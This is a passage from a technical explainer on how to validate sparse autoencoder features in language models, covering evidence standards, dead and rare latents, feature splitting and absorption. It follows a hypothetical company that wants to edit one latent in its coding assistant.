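| It beats the alternatives without undue harm | Detection and control | It outperforms a probe or a prompt that had the same data and tuning effort, with side effects inside the stated limits | A simpler tool does as well, or the side effects exceed the limits |
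| It holds in the target model | Any use in a model other than the one tested | The relevant claims pass again in the target model | Performance there falls below the stated threshold |

Much of the evidence column follows Lamsiyah and colleagues, who grade support for claims about features as weak, moderate or stronger. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected passages where the latent fires, moderate support if it predicts activity on unseen positive and negative examples, and stronger support if it also stays accurate on hard negatives and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. For claims about control, a few selected successes are weak evidence, and most of the Golden Gate Bridge replies are evidence of this kind.

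Some of the claims can be true even if others are false. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or be part of how the model computes it, and that each possibility needs its own tests. A feature can be useful for control even if the account of what it does inside the model is wrong.

For the coding assistant, the most doubtful claim is that zeroing the latent reduces bugs, and it is also easy to test. The company could run 1,000 logged requests with and without the edit and count the functions that fail. If failures go up, the company can drop the plan without checking the label.

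### Matching the wording to the evidence

Researchers can also overstate a sound result. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model that refuses some requests. If certain activations correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is predictable from them. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, she can say that the edit has this effect under the conditions she tested. That result does not yet justify saying that she has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will stop new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

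In the table, evidence of association is enough for the claims about liveness, coverage and labels, but the claim about the edit needs evidence from an intervention. Even a high automated interpretability score is only evidence of association, so it is not enough to support the claim about the edit.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5 per cent of the claims they could score, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supported. The share fell to 47 per cent when they allowed for conventional verbs and phrases like "the circuit". Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight. When seven language models repeated the classification from a fixed prompt, they found a gap between wording and method in 34 to 66 per cent of claims, depending on the model. Their agreement about the strength of the wording was below the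 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

The figure of about half depends a good deal on how one reads a few verbs, including "encodes". The instructions for the annotators treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under association. The advice is still good, because "this latent fires on buggy code" is much easier to prove than "the model knows that this code is buggy". Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper also titled *Position*, examined 10 deliberately chosen papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims.

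The checklist has seven items, including the quantity measured, the alternative explanations not yet ruled out, and the models and inputs the claim applies to. It has no item for side effects or for whether a simpler tool would work better, so it suits explanation more than control.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda and colleagues, would worry less about what a feature represents and judge methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that this success carries over to the real goal only if the task rules out explanations under which a method would pass the task but fail in practice. They cite probes built on SAE latents that failed when the distribution of inputs changed. Their reply is strong when the task differs much from the intended use, but weaker for a company that can test on a representative sample of its own requests.

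### Joining evidence from separate studies

Evidence about a feature often comes from several groups. One trains the SAE, another labels the latents, and a third measures steering, perhaps on a different version of the model. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, July 2026) extends Kane's approach to this situation. The paper is about AI benchmarks, but its main point applies just as well to features. Two conclusions can each have good support even when the conclusion people draw from combining them has none.

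Reynolds proposes a "projectibility audit", which records what each step extends from observed to unobserved cases and the evidence for doing so. The audit describes the start and end of each step using five fields: the object studied, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two steps connect if the end of the first matches the start of the second in every field, or if separate evidence justifies moving from one to the other. The population field must state a rule for including cases, because a phrase like "legal tasks" can refer to two quite different sets.

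Filling in the fields for the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how far apart its two kinds of evidence were:

| Field | Labelling | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The ordinary model | The model with one latent clamped |
| Population | Passages that activate the latent | Conversations, mostly about other things |
| Conditions | Natural activity | Ten times the highest observed activity |
| Outcome | Whether the passage fits the label | What the model writes |

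The label made it reasonable to guess the steering result, but only the steering test could support that guess. Reynolds calls this kind of evidence "replacement". A direct test in the target setting makes an earlier step unnecessary but doesn't show that the step was sound. The company's trial on 1,000 requests would also be replacement. It could justify the edit without showing whether the latent stands for errors in code.

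A guess across such a gap can be wrong. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on real legal databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that tested products from two vendors and found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries for each.

Even when every field matches, the combined conclusion can be wrong. Reynolds imagines AI systems that draft legal memos for lawyers to review. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the defects in a draft, and Z the defects left after review. Predicting Z from B requires

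P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B)

A study of the lawyers may provide only P(Z | D), their success rate averaged over all the systems. This average is a safe substitute if, for a given draft outcome, the benchmark score does not help predict how well review works.

Suppose a low-scoring system produces 90 defects, nearly all invented citations, and the lawyers catch 88. A high-scoring system produces 10, mostly relevant cases that it failed to cite, and they catch 2. Eight defects from the high-scoring system survive, compared with two from the low-scoring system. Applying the lawyers' overall catch rate of 90% to the high-scoring system would give an estimate of only one. A feature that screens code before human review could fail in the same way if the bugs it misses are mostly ones that people also miss.

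Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework can already include all these assumptions, and presents the audit as a systematic way to find them. The main worked example uses hypothetical results, so it shows how to carry out an audit but not how often audits would catch mistakes.

### What an abstract label means

People mostly agree about what counts as the Golden Gate Bridge, but not about what counts as deception. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Kane's approach gives too little help with contested concepts because it focuses more on the inferences people draw from a score than on what the score is supposed to measure.

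Freiesleben prefers the nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A concept in such a network gets its meaning from its predicted relations to other concepts and to observable things. Reasoning, for example, should be associated with success on logic puzzles and with good working memory. Freiesleben also rejects Borsboom's causal account for language models, because it requires the ability to exist inside the model. Findings like the Golden Gate Bridge feature partly support that account, but Freiesleben judges them too narrow to establish anything as complex as reasoning.

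The argument is about benchmarks of abilities, but it also reveals a weakness in the table. The claim "the label is right" is vague for a deception latent, though clear for a bridge latent. A user could make it more precise by predicting that the latent will fire on lies, mostly stay inactive on honest mistakes, sarcasm and fiction, and become more active when the text gives a speaker some reason to mislead. Each prediction is testable, and a few failures would show that the label was wrong or too broad.

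A network of this kind strengthens one claim in Kane's argument without replacing the rest. As Reynolds replies, even a well-supported account of a capability does not show that a relation found in a base model still holds in the finished product, or that people will catch the product's errors. Freiesleben allows that the approaches may be complementary, and that networks would benefit from Kane's tradition on questions about the legal or ethical implications of scores. Reuse raises such practical questions from the start, so it needs Kane's argument for the use as a whole, and a network for any label whose meaning is in dispute.

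### A low rating for features as a class

Mechanistic Validity also gives verdicts, which the other proposals do not. Mechanistic Validity's home page names no author, and no paper appears to accompany the project, so the ratings deserve only as much trust as the reasons behind them. Its authors designed it mainly for claims about circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. It has 27 criteria in five groups:

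- Construct: the claim names a coherent concept.
- Measurement: the instrument is reliable.
- Internal: interventions show that the component does the job.
- External: the result holds at other strengths, on other inputs and in other models.
- Interpretive: the story stays within the evidence.

A claim's weakest group limits its verdict. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features rates them as weak in all five groups and places them in the bottom two of five tiers, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". Its main reasons are that there is little evidence that a different method or a new training run would find the same features, and that little has been done to rule out other labels. It also objects that passages on which a latent fires cannot confirm a label that came from those same passages. These criticisms are fair, and using held-out text addresses only the last one.

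The low rating applies only to the claim that features are real units with which the model computes, which explanations often depend on but a detector does not. Some details in the case study are also unreliable. It reports that output is incoherent at ten times typical activity and above, but the Golden Gate Bridge replies were coherent at ten times the maximum. It also describes side effects as almost never measured, but Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work showing that constantly amplifying refusal features can impair unrelated abilities.

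The tiers are also inconsistent. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported", but the project's *Verdicts* page ranks it above. *The Five Validity Types* also says that no published paper has reached the top tier, while the *Case Studies* page puts two findings there, both from toy models. For now, the project is more useful as a list of questions than as a source of grades.

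### Where the analogy with tests breaks down

An SAE's latents do not exist until someone trains the SAE, so in the words of Mechanistic Validity, "the instrument creates the object". An algebra test, by contrast, measures whatever skill in algebra students already have.

The concepts an SAE appears to find can depend on how often each pattern of activations occurs in its training text. For example, an SAE with only two latents can rebuild the activations (3, 1) exactly with either of two pairs of directions. The axis pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), does so as 3 of the first and 1 of the second. The diagonal pair, (1, 1) and (1, −1), does so as 2 of the first and 1 of the second. Leaving out the factor λ, the sparsity penalty is 4 for the axis pair and 3√2, or about 4.2, for the diagonal pair, so the axis pair has the lower penalty. For activations of (2, 2), the penalties are 4 and about 2.8, so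 the diagonal pair has the lower penalty.

Both pairs span the same plane, and something similar seems to happen in practice. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can change from one training run to another while the subspaces they occupy recur. Circuits have a related problem, which is that defensible analyses of one model on one task can reach different conclusions. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the two most common conclusions attribute the behaviour to early layers (41 per cent of analyses) and to late layers (28 per cent).

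For detection and control, this point requires little change to the testing framework. The company can treat its SAE as a fixed tool, and a latent that catches bugs is just as useful even if another training run would not have produced it. Explanation is harder. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, which here means looking for the same unit with another SAE or method. If only the subspace recurs, the user should make a claim about the subspace. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem, since they still dispute whether some of the traits they measure exist.

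The analogy is also weak because steering changes the thing measured. A test barely changes the student, but once the company clamps a latent, its evidence about the ordinary model is about a system it no longer runs. The rest of the network may also respond to the change. Hu and colleagues compare this with experiments on zebra finches, in which briefly silencing one song area disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage causes only a temporary deficit. In language models, later components can partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, so a small effect does not prove that the ablated part was unimportant.

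An edit can even activate a pathway that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe such a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be illustrated with two numbers, u and v. Suppose u tracks a concept but affects nothing, while v controls the answer but is normally 0. One input gives (u, v) = (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). Copying the value along the direction (1, 1) from the first input to the second turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer changes because v is now 1, even though the unedited model never used the concept to choose its answer.

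The framework works well for control because testing already covers treatments that change people. A school district cannot see how the same child would do both with and without an extra year before kindergarten, but the company can run the same request with and without the edit, so it can measure benefits and side effects directly on the altered model. For explanation, the framework identifies the gap between evidence from the edited model and claims about the unedited one, but does not close it. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using replacement values that occur naturally and testing alternative pathways, which brings the evidence closer to the unedited model. A user whose only evidence comes from strong clamping should claim only that the edit changes the output.

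## Finding out which latents are usable: dead and rarely active ones

Before the company zeroes latent 41,207 in its coding assistant, it should check that the latent fires on its customers' requests. If the latent never fires, zeroing it changes nothing, so the edit would pass every test for side effects without fixing any bugs. The check takes little compute, since the company only has to run the encoder over some text and count how often the latent fires, but the count depends on which text it uses and how much.

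### How a latent dies

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. When a latent's sum wᵢ · x + aᵢ is negative, its activity is zero and stays zero after a slight change to its weights, so its encoder weights get no gradient from that token. If the sum is negative on every token, the encoder weights stop changing and the latent usually stays inactive. In SAEs that keep only the k largest latents, a latent with a positive sum can also die if k others are always larger.

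Many latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same SAE design on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72 per cent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to a constant offset in the activations. Write μ for the average activation, and the encoder's product splits into a fixed part and a part that varies with the input:

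wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Suppose one number in x is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero by about 1. If a latent starts with a weight of −0.01 on that number, its input from that number is about −10, and the other numbers vary too little to bring the total above zero, so the latent is inactive on every token. If the weight starts at +0.01, the input is about +10 and the latent is active on every token.

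### Three ways to revive latents

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used resampling, which restarts dead latents where the SAE is doing badly:

1. At four points in training, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Measure the loss on 819,200 inputs. For each dead latent, draw one of these at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
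3. Point the latent's decoder direction at that input. Point its encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its constant to zero.

The short encoder weights make the revived latent fire only weakly at first. Even so, the loss jumped after each round of resampling, and resampling too often made training diverge. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses resampling, but switches it off when more than 80 per cent of latents are dead.

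Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* introduced ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss to revive dead latents. A second pass runs only the latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. An exponential always has a positive slope, so these latents get a gradient again. The method scales their combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂, and calculates the squared difference between the two. It then rescales this difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Often no dead latents remained, but the method roughly doubled the computation needed. In an April 2024 note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic said that it used neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1 per cent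 of its latents were dead at the end of training.

The auxiliary loss of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is simpler. It flags latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, takes the most nearly active of them (typically 512), and uses them to reconstruct the error e = x − x̂. If ê is their attempt, training minimises

L + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖²

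This adds only about 10 per cent to the compute required. Gao and colleagues also started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Without such measures, they found that up to 90 per cent of latents died. With both measures, 7 per cent were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and reconstructed activations from GPT-4.

Simon and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss speeds up the recovery of latents that are outranked for the top k, but not of those whose sums are always negative. In their worst cases, at least 75 per cent of latents stayed dead despite it. Subtracting the average activation beforehand worked much better, cutting the share of latents dead at the start on AlphaFold3 from 98 per cent to under 5. All these remedies are designed to improve reconstruction, so a revived latent's label needs as much evidence as any other's.

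### The same latent can be dead in one sample and live in another

If a latent fires on a share p of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it stays silent through a sample of N tokens is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

A latent that fires on one token in ten million has a 90 per cent chance of looking dead in a sample of 1 million tokens. That chance falls to 37 per cent in a sample of 10 million, and there is almost no chance in 100 million. Real firings cluster in a few documents, so real samples miss rare latents more often than this.

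Simon and colleagues derive a similar dependence for latents at the start of training. Let γ be the length of the average activation divided by the typical spread around it. The expected share of latents whose sums never rise above zero is

Φ(−C/γ), with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 3, a sample of 100,000 gives 7.8 per cent dead and a sample of 10 million gives 4.2 per cent, with no change to the SAE.

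Thresholds also vary within single papers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats units as dead after 100 training steps without firing for GPT-2, but after 1,000 for Mistral. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial activations, found that latents it had counted as dead still fired occasionally, but too rarely for its window to detect.

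The kind of text matters at least as much as the amount. A latent that responds to the programming language COBOL might fire on one in a hundred million tokens of web text, but on one in a thousand at a bank that maintains COBOL systems. It would probably appear dead in a 10-million-token web sample, while 1 million tokens from the bank would contain about 1,000 firings. A dead latent can also start firing again when developers fine-tune the model. So the company can't use the share of latents that were dead on the SAE's training data to determine which ones fire on its own requests.

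### Reported dead shares

In 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that roughly 2, 35 and 65 per cent of latents were dead in their dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens. The eightfold increase from 4 to 34 million latents therefore raised the number of live ones only about fourfold, to 12 million. They used the training method that Anthropic had described a month earlier, when it reported that less than 1 per cent of latents were dead, so a low dead share in one dictionary evidently does not carry over to a much larger one.

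Recent figures still vary widely, even for a single model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the developers of the Qwen language models, describes the number of dead latents as "negligible" in almost all its dictionaries, including some for Qwen3-8B, without giving a number or reference sample. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 77.4 per cent dead latents in a standard SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Tripling the dictionary raised the share to 89.4 per cent, so 33,000 extra latents added only about 1,500 live ones. A variant that scores latents by the direction of the activations, ignoring their size, had 28.2 per cent dead.

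Both reports could be right, since their training setups differed. *Qwen-Scope* used the auxiliary loss and filtered out activations of extreme size, which were most common in Qwen3-8B and one smaller model. The runs in *Size Doesn't Matter* also used only 50 million tokens, while Gao and colleagues' largest SAE used 40 billion.

Letting more latents fire at once lowers the share that are dead, so a low share is not always a good sign. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on a medical search system's text vectors. With 64 latents active per text, 29.4 per cent were dead, and with 256 active, 4.1 per cent. With 64 still active, the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 (0.4 per cent), averaged over three runs. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a community project, lists only 1.73 per cent dead among 49,152 latents at layer 8 of a small Google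 model, but an average of 1,151 latents are active there at once, compared with fewer than 300 in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs.

A dictionary can score well on other common quality measures even when a large part of it is unused. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two such measures: how well their dictionaries rebuild the model's activations, and how much of the model's performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals.

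### What a dead latent can still do

A dead latent never activates, so nobody can label it by reading the passages that activate it. Used as a detector, it never flags anything, so it produces no false positives but misses every true case. Ablating it has no effect because its activity is already zero.

A user can still steer with a dead latent, in a sense, because its decoder direction exists whether or not the latent ever fires. Clamping the latent to 5 adds 5dᵢ to the activations at every token. For additive steering, the user has to choose a strength by hand because the usual reference level, the latent's highest observed activation, is zero. A strong enough push may well change what the model writes, perhaps usefully. But there are no passages where the latent fires to link its direction to a concept, so the result is evidence only about the edit. If the user then names the latent after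 its effect, the name isn't independent evidence for using it.

A latent can fail to detect a feature even when its decoder direction closely matches that feature. A toy experiment from July 2026 tested this by training SAEs on a small model whose true features were known, then finding latents whose decoder directions closely matched those features. In one SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present on its own. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its feature, where 1 means an identical direction and researchers often accept 0.90 as a match. That SAE was deliberately weak, and only 2 of 22 failed in the best configuration. This was a small test by a single author, and it provides little evidence about how common the problem is in large dictionaries.

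A latent may also fail to activate on a relevant passage because a more specific latent activates instead, which researchers call feature absorption. Its inactivity there therefore doesn't prove that it is dead.

### Latents that fire too rarely to check

Bricken and colleagues found that many latents in their small model still fired occasionally but were not useful. In one dictionary, a cluster of them fired on about one token in ten million, and almost none of the latents in such clusters were interpretable. They called these latents "de facto dead" and noted that more of them stopped firing entirely with longer training. A February 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread suggests that these latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so training kept reducing their activity.

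Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues and described his results in a comment published with their paper. His dictionary had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder weights, and a single input made 95 per cent of them fire. Reporting only that no latents were dead would therefore have been very misleading.

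Even a meaningful latent may fire too rarely for anyone to test its label. Bricken and colleagues dropped latents with fewer than 20 examples from their automated tests. That minimum is low, because even if all 20 passages fit the label, the true share of misfits could be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 passages without a misfit. For a latent that fires on one token in ten million, finding 300 firings would require about 3 billion tokens.

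Some rare latents are worth keeping, since specific concepts are rare in ordinary text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, found that less frequent latents tended to score slightly better on automated interpretability. An operator who wants to catch requests about nerve agents can collect text on that subject, where the right latent should fire often. This sample can show whether the latent fires when it should, but the operator also needs plenty of ordinary text to estimate its false alarm rate.

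### Latents that fire on almost everything

At the other extreme are dense latents, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. The paper argues that many of them carry real information, although many researchers had suspected they were artefacts of training. When the researchers removed the space spanned by these latents and trained a new SAE, far fewer dense latents formed. If dense latents were purely an artefact of training, new ones should have appeared anyway. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct a single line in the activation space. Some dense latents tracked a token's position in the text, and others its part of speech or how uncertain the model's next prediction was.

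This is good evidence that the activations contain dense signals, but it doesn't show that every dense latent represents one. Simon and colleagues predict always-on latents wherever the activations have a large offset, and those latents mostly reflect the offset. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent firing, which eliminated every latent that fired more than 10 per cent of the time. If some of those latents would have carried real information, the SAE must now spread that information over other latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

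Dense latents are awkward to reuse even when they mean something. If a latent fires independently on 30 per cent of tokens, a rule that flags any passage where it fires will flag 99.9 per cent of 20-token passages. A detector would need a threshold on how strongly the latent fires. Ablating the latent would also change the model's activations on 30 per cent of tokens, which could cause many side effects.

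### What to report

Anyone who publishes or reuses a dictionary should report the total number of latents, the text used to count activations and the length of that text, the thresholds for dead, rare and dense latents, and the share of latents that each threshold excludes. The total matters because researchers often score only live latents. If 65 per cent of a dictionary's latents are dead and 80 per cent of the live ones have good labels, only 28 per cent of all its latents have good labels.

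The company's report might read: "Of 65,536 latents, 9,830 (15.0 per cent) never fired on 20 million tokens of requests and replies logged in November. Another 16,384 (25.0 per cent) fired fewer than 300 times, and 66 (0.1 per cent) fired on more than a tenth of tokens. We excluded all of these, which make up 40.1 per cent of the dictionary." The report should also state how often latent 41,207 fired on the tokens the model wrote, since the planned edit applies only to those tokens.

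## Checking whether one latent covers the concept: splitting, absorption and retraining

Suppose latent 41,207 fires thousands of times in the company's logs, so there is plenty of data to test it on. It may still respond to only some kinds of bug, as Templeton and colleagues suspected of their "errors in code" latent. It would then make a poor alarm even if every firing were correct, because it would miss the other kinds.

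### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that one latent in a small dictionary can correspond to several narrower latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. In one of their examples, a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text (recounted in Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*).

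How much this matters depends on the use. In a hypothetical sample of code, 1,000 tokens contain an error. Latent 41,207 fires on 600 of them, all misspelled names. A second latent fires on 250 values of the wrong type, and a third fires on 100 divisions by zero. No latent fires on the remaining 50. The three latents also fire on 30, 20 and 150 tokens, respectively, that contain no error.

| Latents used | Errors caught | Recall | False alarms | Precision | Errors untouched by ablation |
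|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.95 | 400 |
| First and second | 850 | 0.85 | 50 | 0.94 | 150 |
| All three | 950 | 0.95 | 200 | 0.83 | 50 |

Recall is the share of errors that the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Using all three latents raises recall from 0.60 to 0.95. But the third latent adds more false alarms than correct ones, so a company with few reviewers might leave it out.

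Ablating the first latent changes nothing on the other 400 tokens, which are 40 per cent of the cases. If the company ablated it and the number of bugs barely changed, it might conclude that the model makes little use of its information about errors, even though the ablation left those tokens untouched.

The company can't find those 400 misses by reading passages on which the latent fires, so it needs a sample of bugs found another way, such as through failed tests. A small sample gives only a rough estimate, since a recall of 0.60 measured on 100 bugs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.70. The company should also calculate recall for each kind of bug, because the average doesn't show that recall here is perfect for misspelled names and zero for everything else.

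The same split can be harmless or even useful for explanation. If the second latent fires, an engineer learns that the model has registered a type error, which is more informative than learning only that something is wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary had a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. They did not consider this a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail might suit a given purpose.

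Latent 41,207 is inactive on every division by zero, including those the model has detected, so the engineer would be wrong to conclude from an inactive latent that the model has detected nothing. The general category may also disappear from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. After the split, no single latent represents the general concept, though the model may well use it.

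### The first-letter experiment

The gaps in this example are easy to describe once found, but Chanin and colleagues discovered a less predictable kind. They studied the first letter of a word, a concept with an unambiguous right answer. They gave Gemma 2 2B two worked examples and then a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the residual stream at that word.

They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 per cent of the words. On the other 20 per cent, they compared each probe with the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. They tested all the residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for this model. They also trained SAEs of their own on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

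No SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes' F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

Latent 6510 at layer 3 looked like a clear "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

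Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085 to test whether it carried the spelling information. This affected the model's answer for "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They called this phenomenon feature absorption because the specific latent had absorbed part of the general latent's function.

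Their measure of how often this happens works as follows:

1. Find the latents that together classify a letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for ordinary splitting.
2. Collect the words that all these latents miss and the probe gets right.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active latent would hurt the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
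5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe gets right.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the highest average rates in their main comparison as about 0.35. Bussmann and colleagues later measured 0.49 in an SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token. These rates are probably too low, because the measure doesn't count cases where the general latent fires weakly or several specific latents together fire in its place. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

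*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* questions what the rates mean. The rates come from comparing latents with probes that researchers trained for concepts they chose, which may not match the units the model uses. A dictionary could differ from the researchers' list of concepts and still describe the model correctly. This is a fair objection to treating absorption as a mistaken description of the model. But the latent still misses "short", which is a problem for anyone who wants to detect every word starting with S.

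### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that the training loss can favour absorption when one concept implies another. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activations are f₁ + f₂ on "short" and f₁ on other words starting with S. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and give the two latents these weights:

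w₁ = f₁ − δf₂, w₂ = f₂

d₁ = f₁, d₂ = f₂ + δf₁

On "short", the general latent's activity is z₁ = 1 − δ and the specific latent's is z₂ = 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

This is exact for every value of δ, so the reconstruction term in the loss cannot tell the solutions apart. The total activity on "short" is 2 − δ. If "short" occurs with probability p₁₁ and other S words with probability p₁₀, the average total is

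p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Average total activity falls as δ rises, so a penalty on it favours full absorption. In one simulation, the general concept was present in 25 per cent of cases and the specific concept in 5 per cent, always alongside the general one. Full absorption lowered average total activity from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, which many SAEs include in the penalty. Including it weakens the incentive for absorption but doesn't remove it. The penalty on "short" becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Training SAEs that keep only the k largest activations creates a similar incentive, because full absorption uses one latent where two would otherwise be active.

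The simulations also show that absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept, its latent often still fired alongside the specific concept's latent, but weakly. The general concept's latent had an activation of 1 when that concept occurred alone and 0.22 when both concepts occurred at strength 1. If the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75 while the specific concept was present, the activation fell to zero. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss all of these cases of absorption, though a count of how often the latent fires would include some of them.

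Absorption also affects control. With δ = 1, ablating the "starts with S" latent does not remove the spelling information on "short", but ablating the "short" latent removes it along with everything else about the word. Steering with the "short" latent also pushes the model towards the letter S, because d₂ contains f₁.

### Whether larger dictionaries reach the true units

If these problems arise only because the dictionary is too small, a large enough one should find the units the model really uses. Leask and colleagues call a set of such units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with two new methods.

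The first, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent adds new information. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, so the researchers use it to replace its counterparts there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents into these two groups by their highest cosine similarity to any decoder direction in the smaller SAE, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2.

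Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger SAE with no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher on inputs where that latent was active than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. They kept finding new latents at each increase in size up to 12,288 latents, so a user has no obvious size at which to stop.

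For the second method, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

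The stitching result is the stronger of the two. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so its latents leave out much of what the original latents contain. It is also trained for sparsity, so its latents may not be any more basic than the originals. Still, the larger dictionary's latents evidently aren't all atomic, and Leask and colleagues sensibly advise trying several dictionary sizes on the task at hand before choosing one.

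### Retraining as a test of reliability

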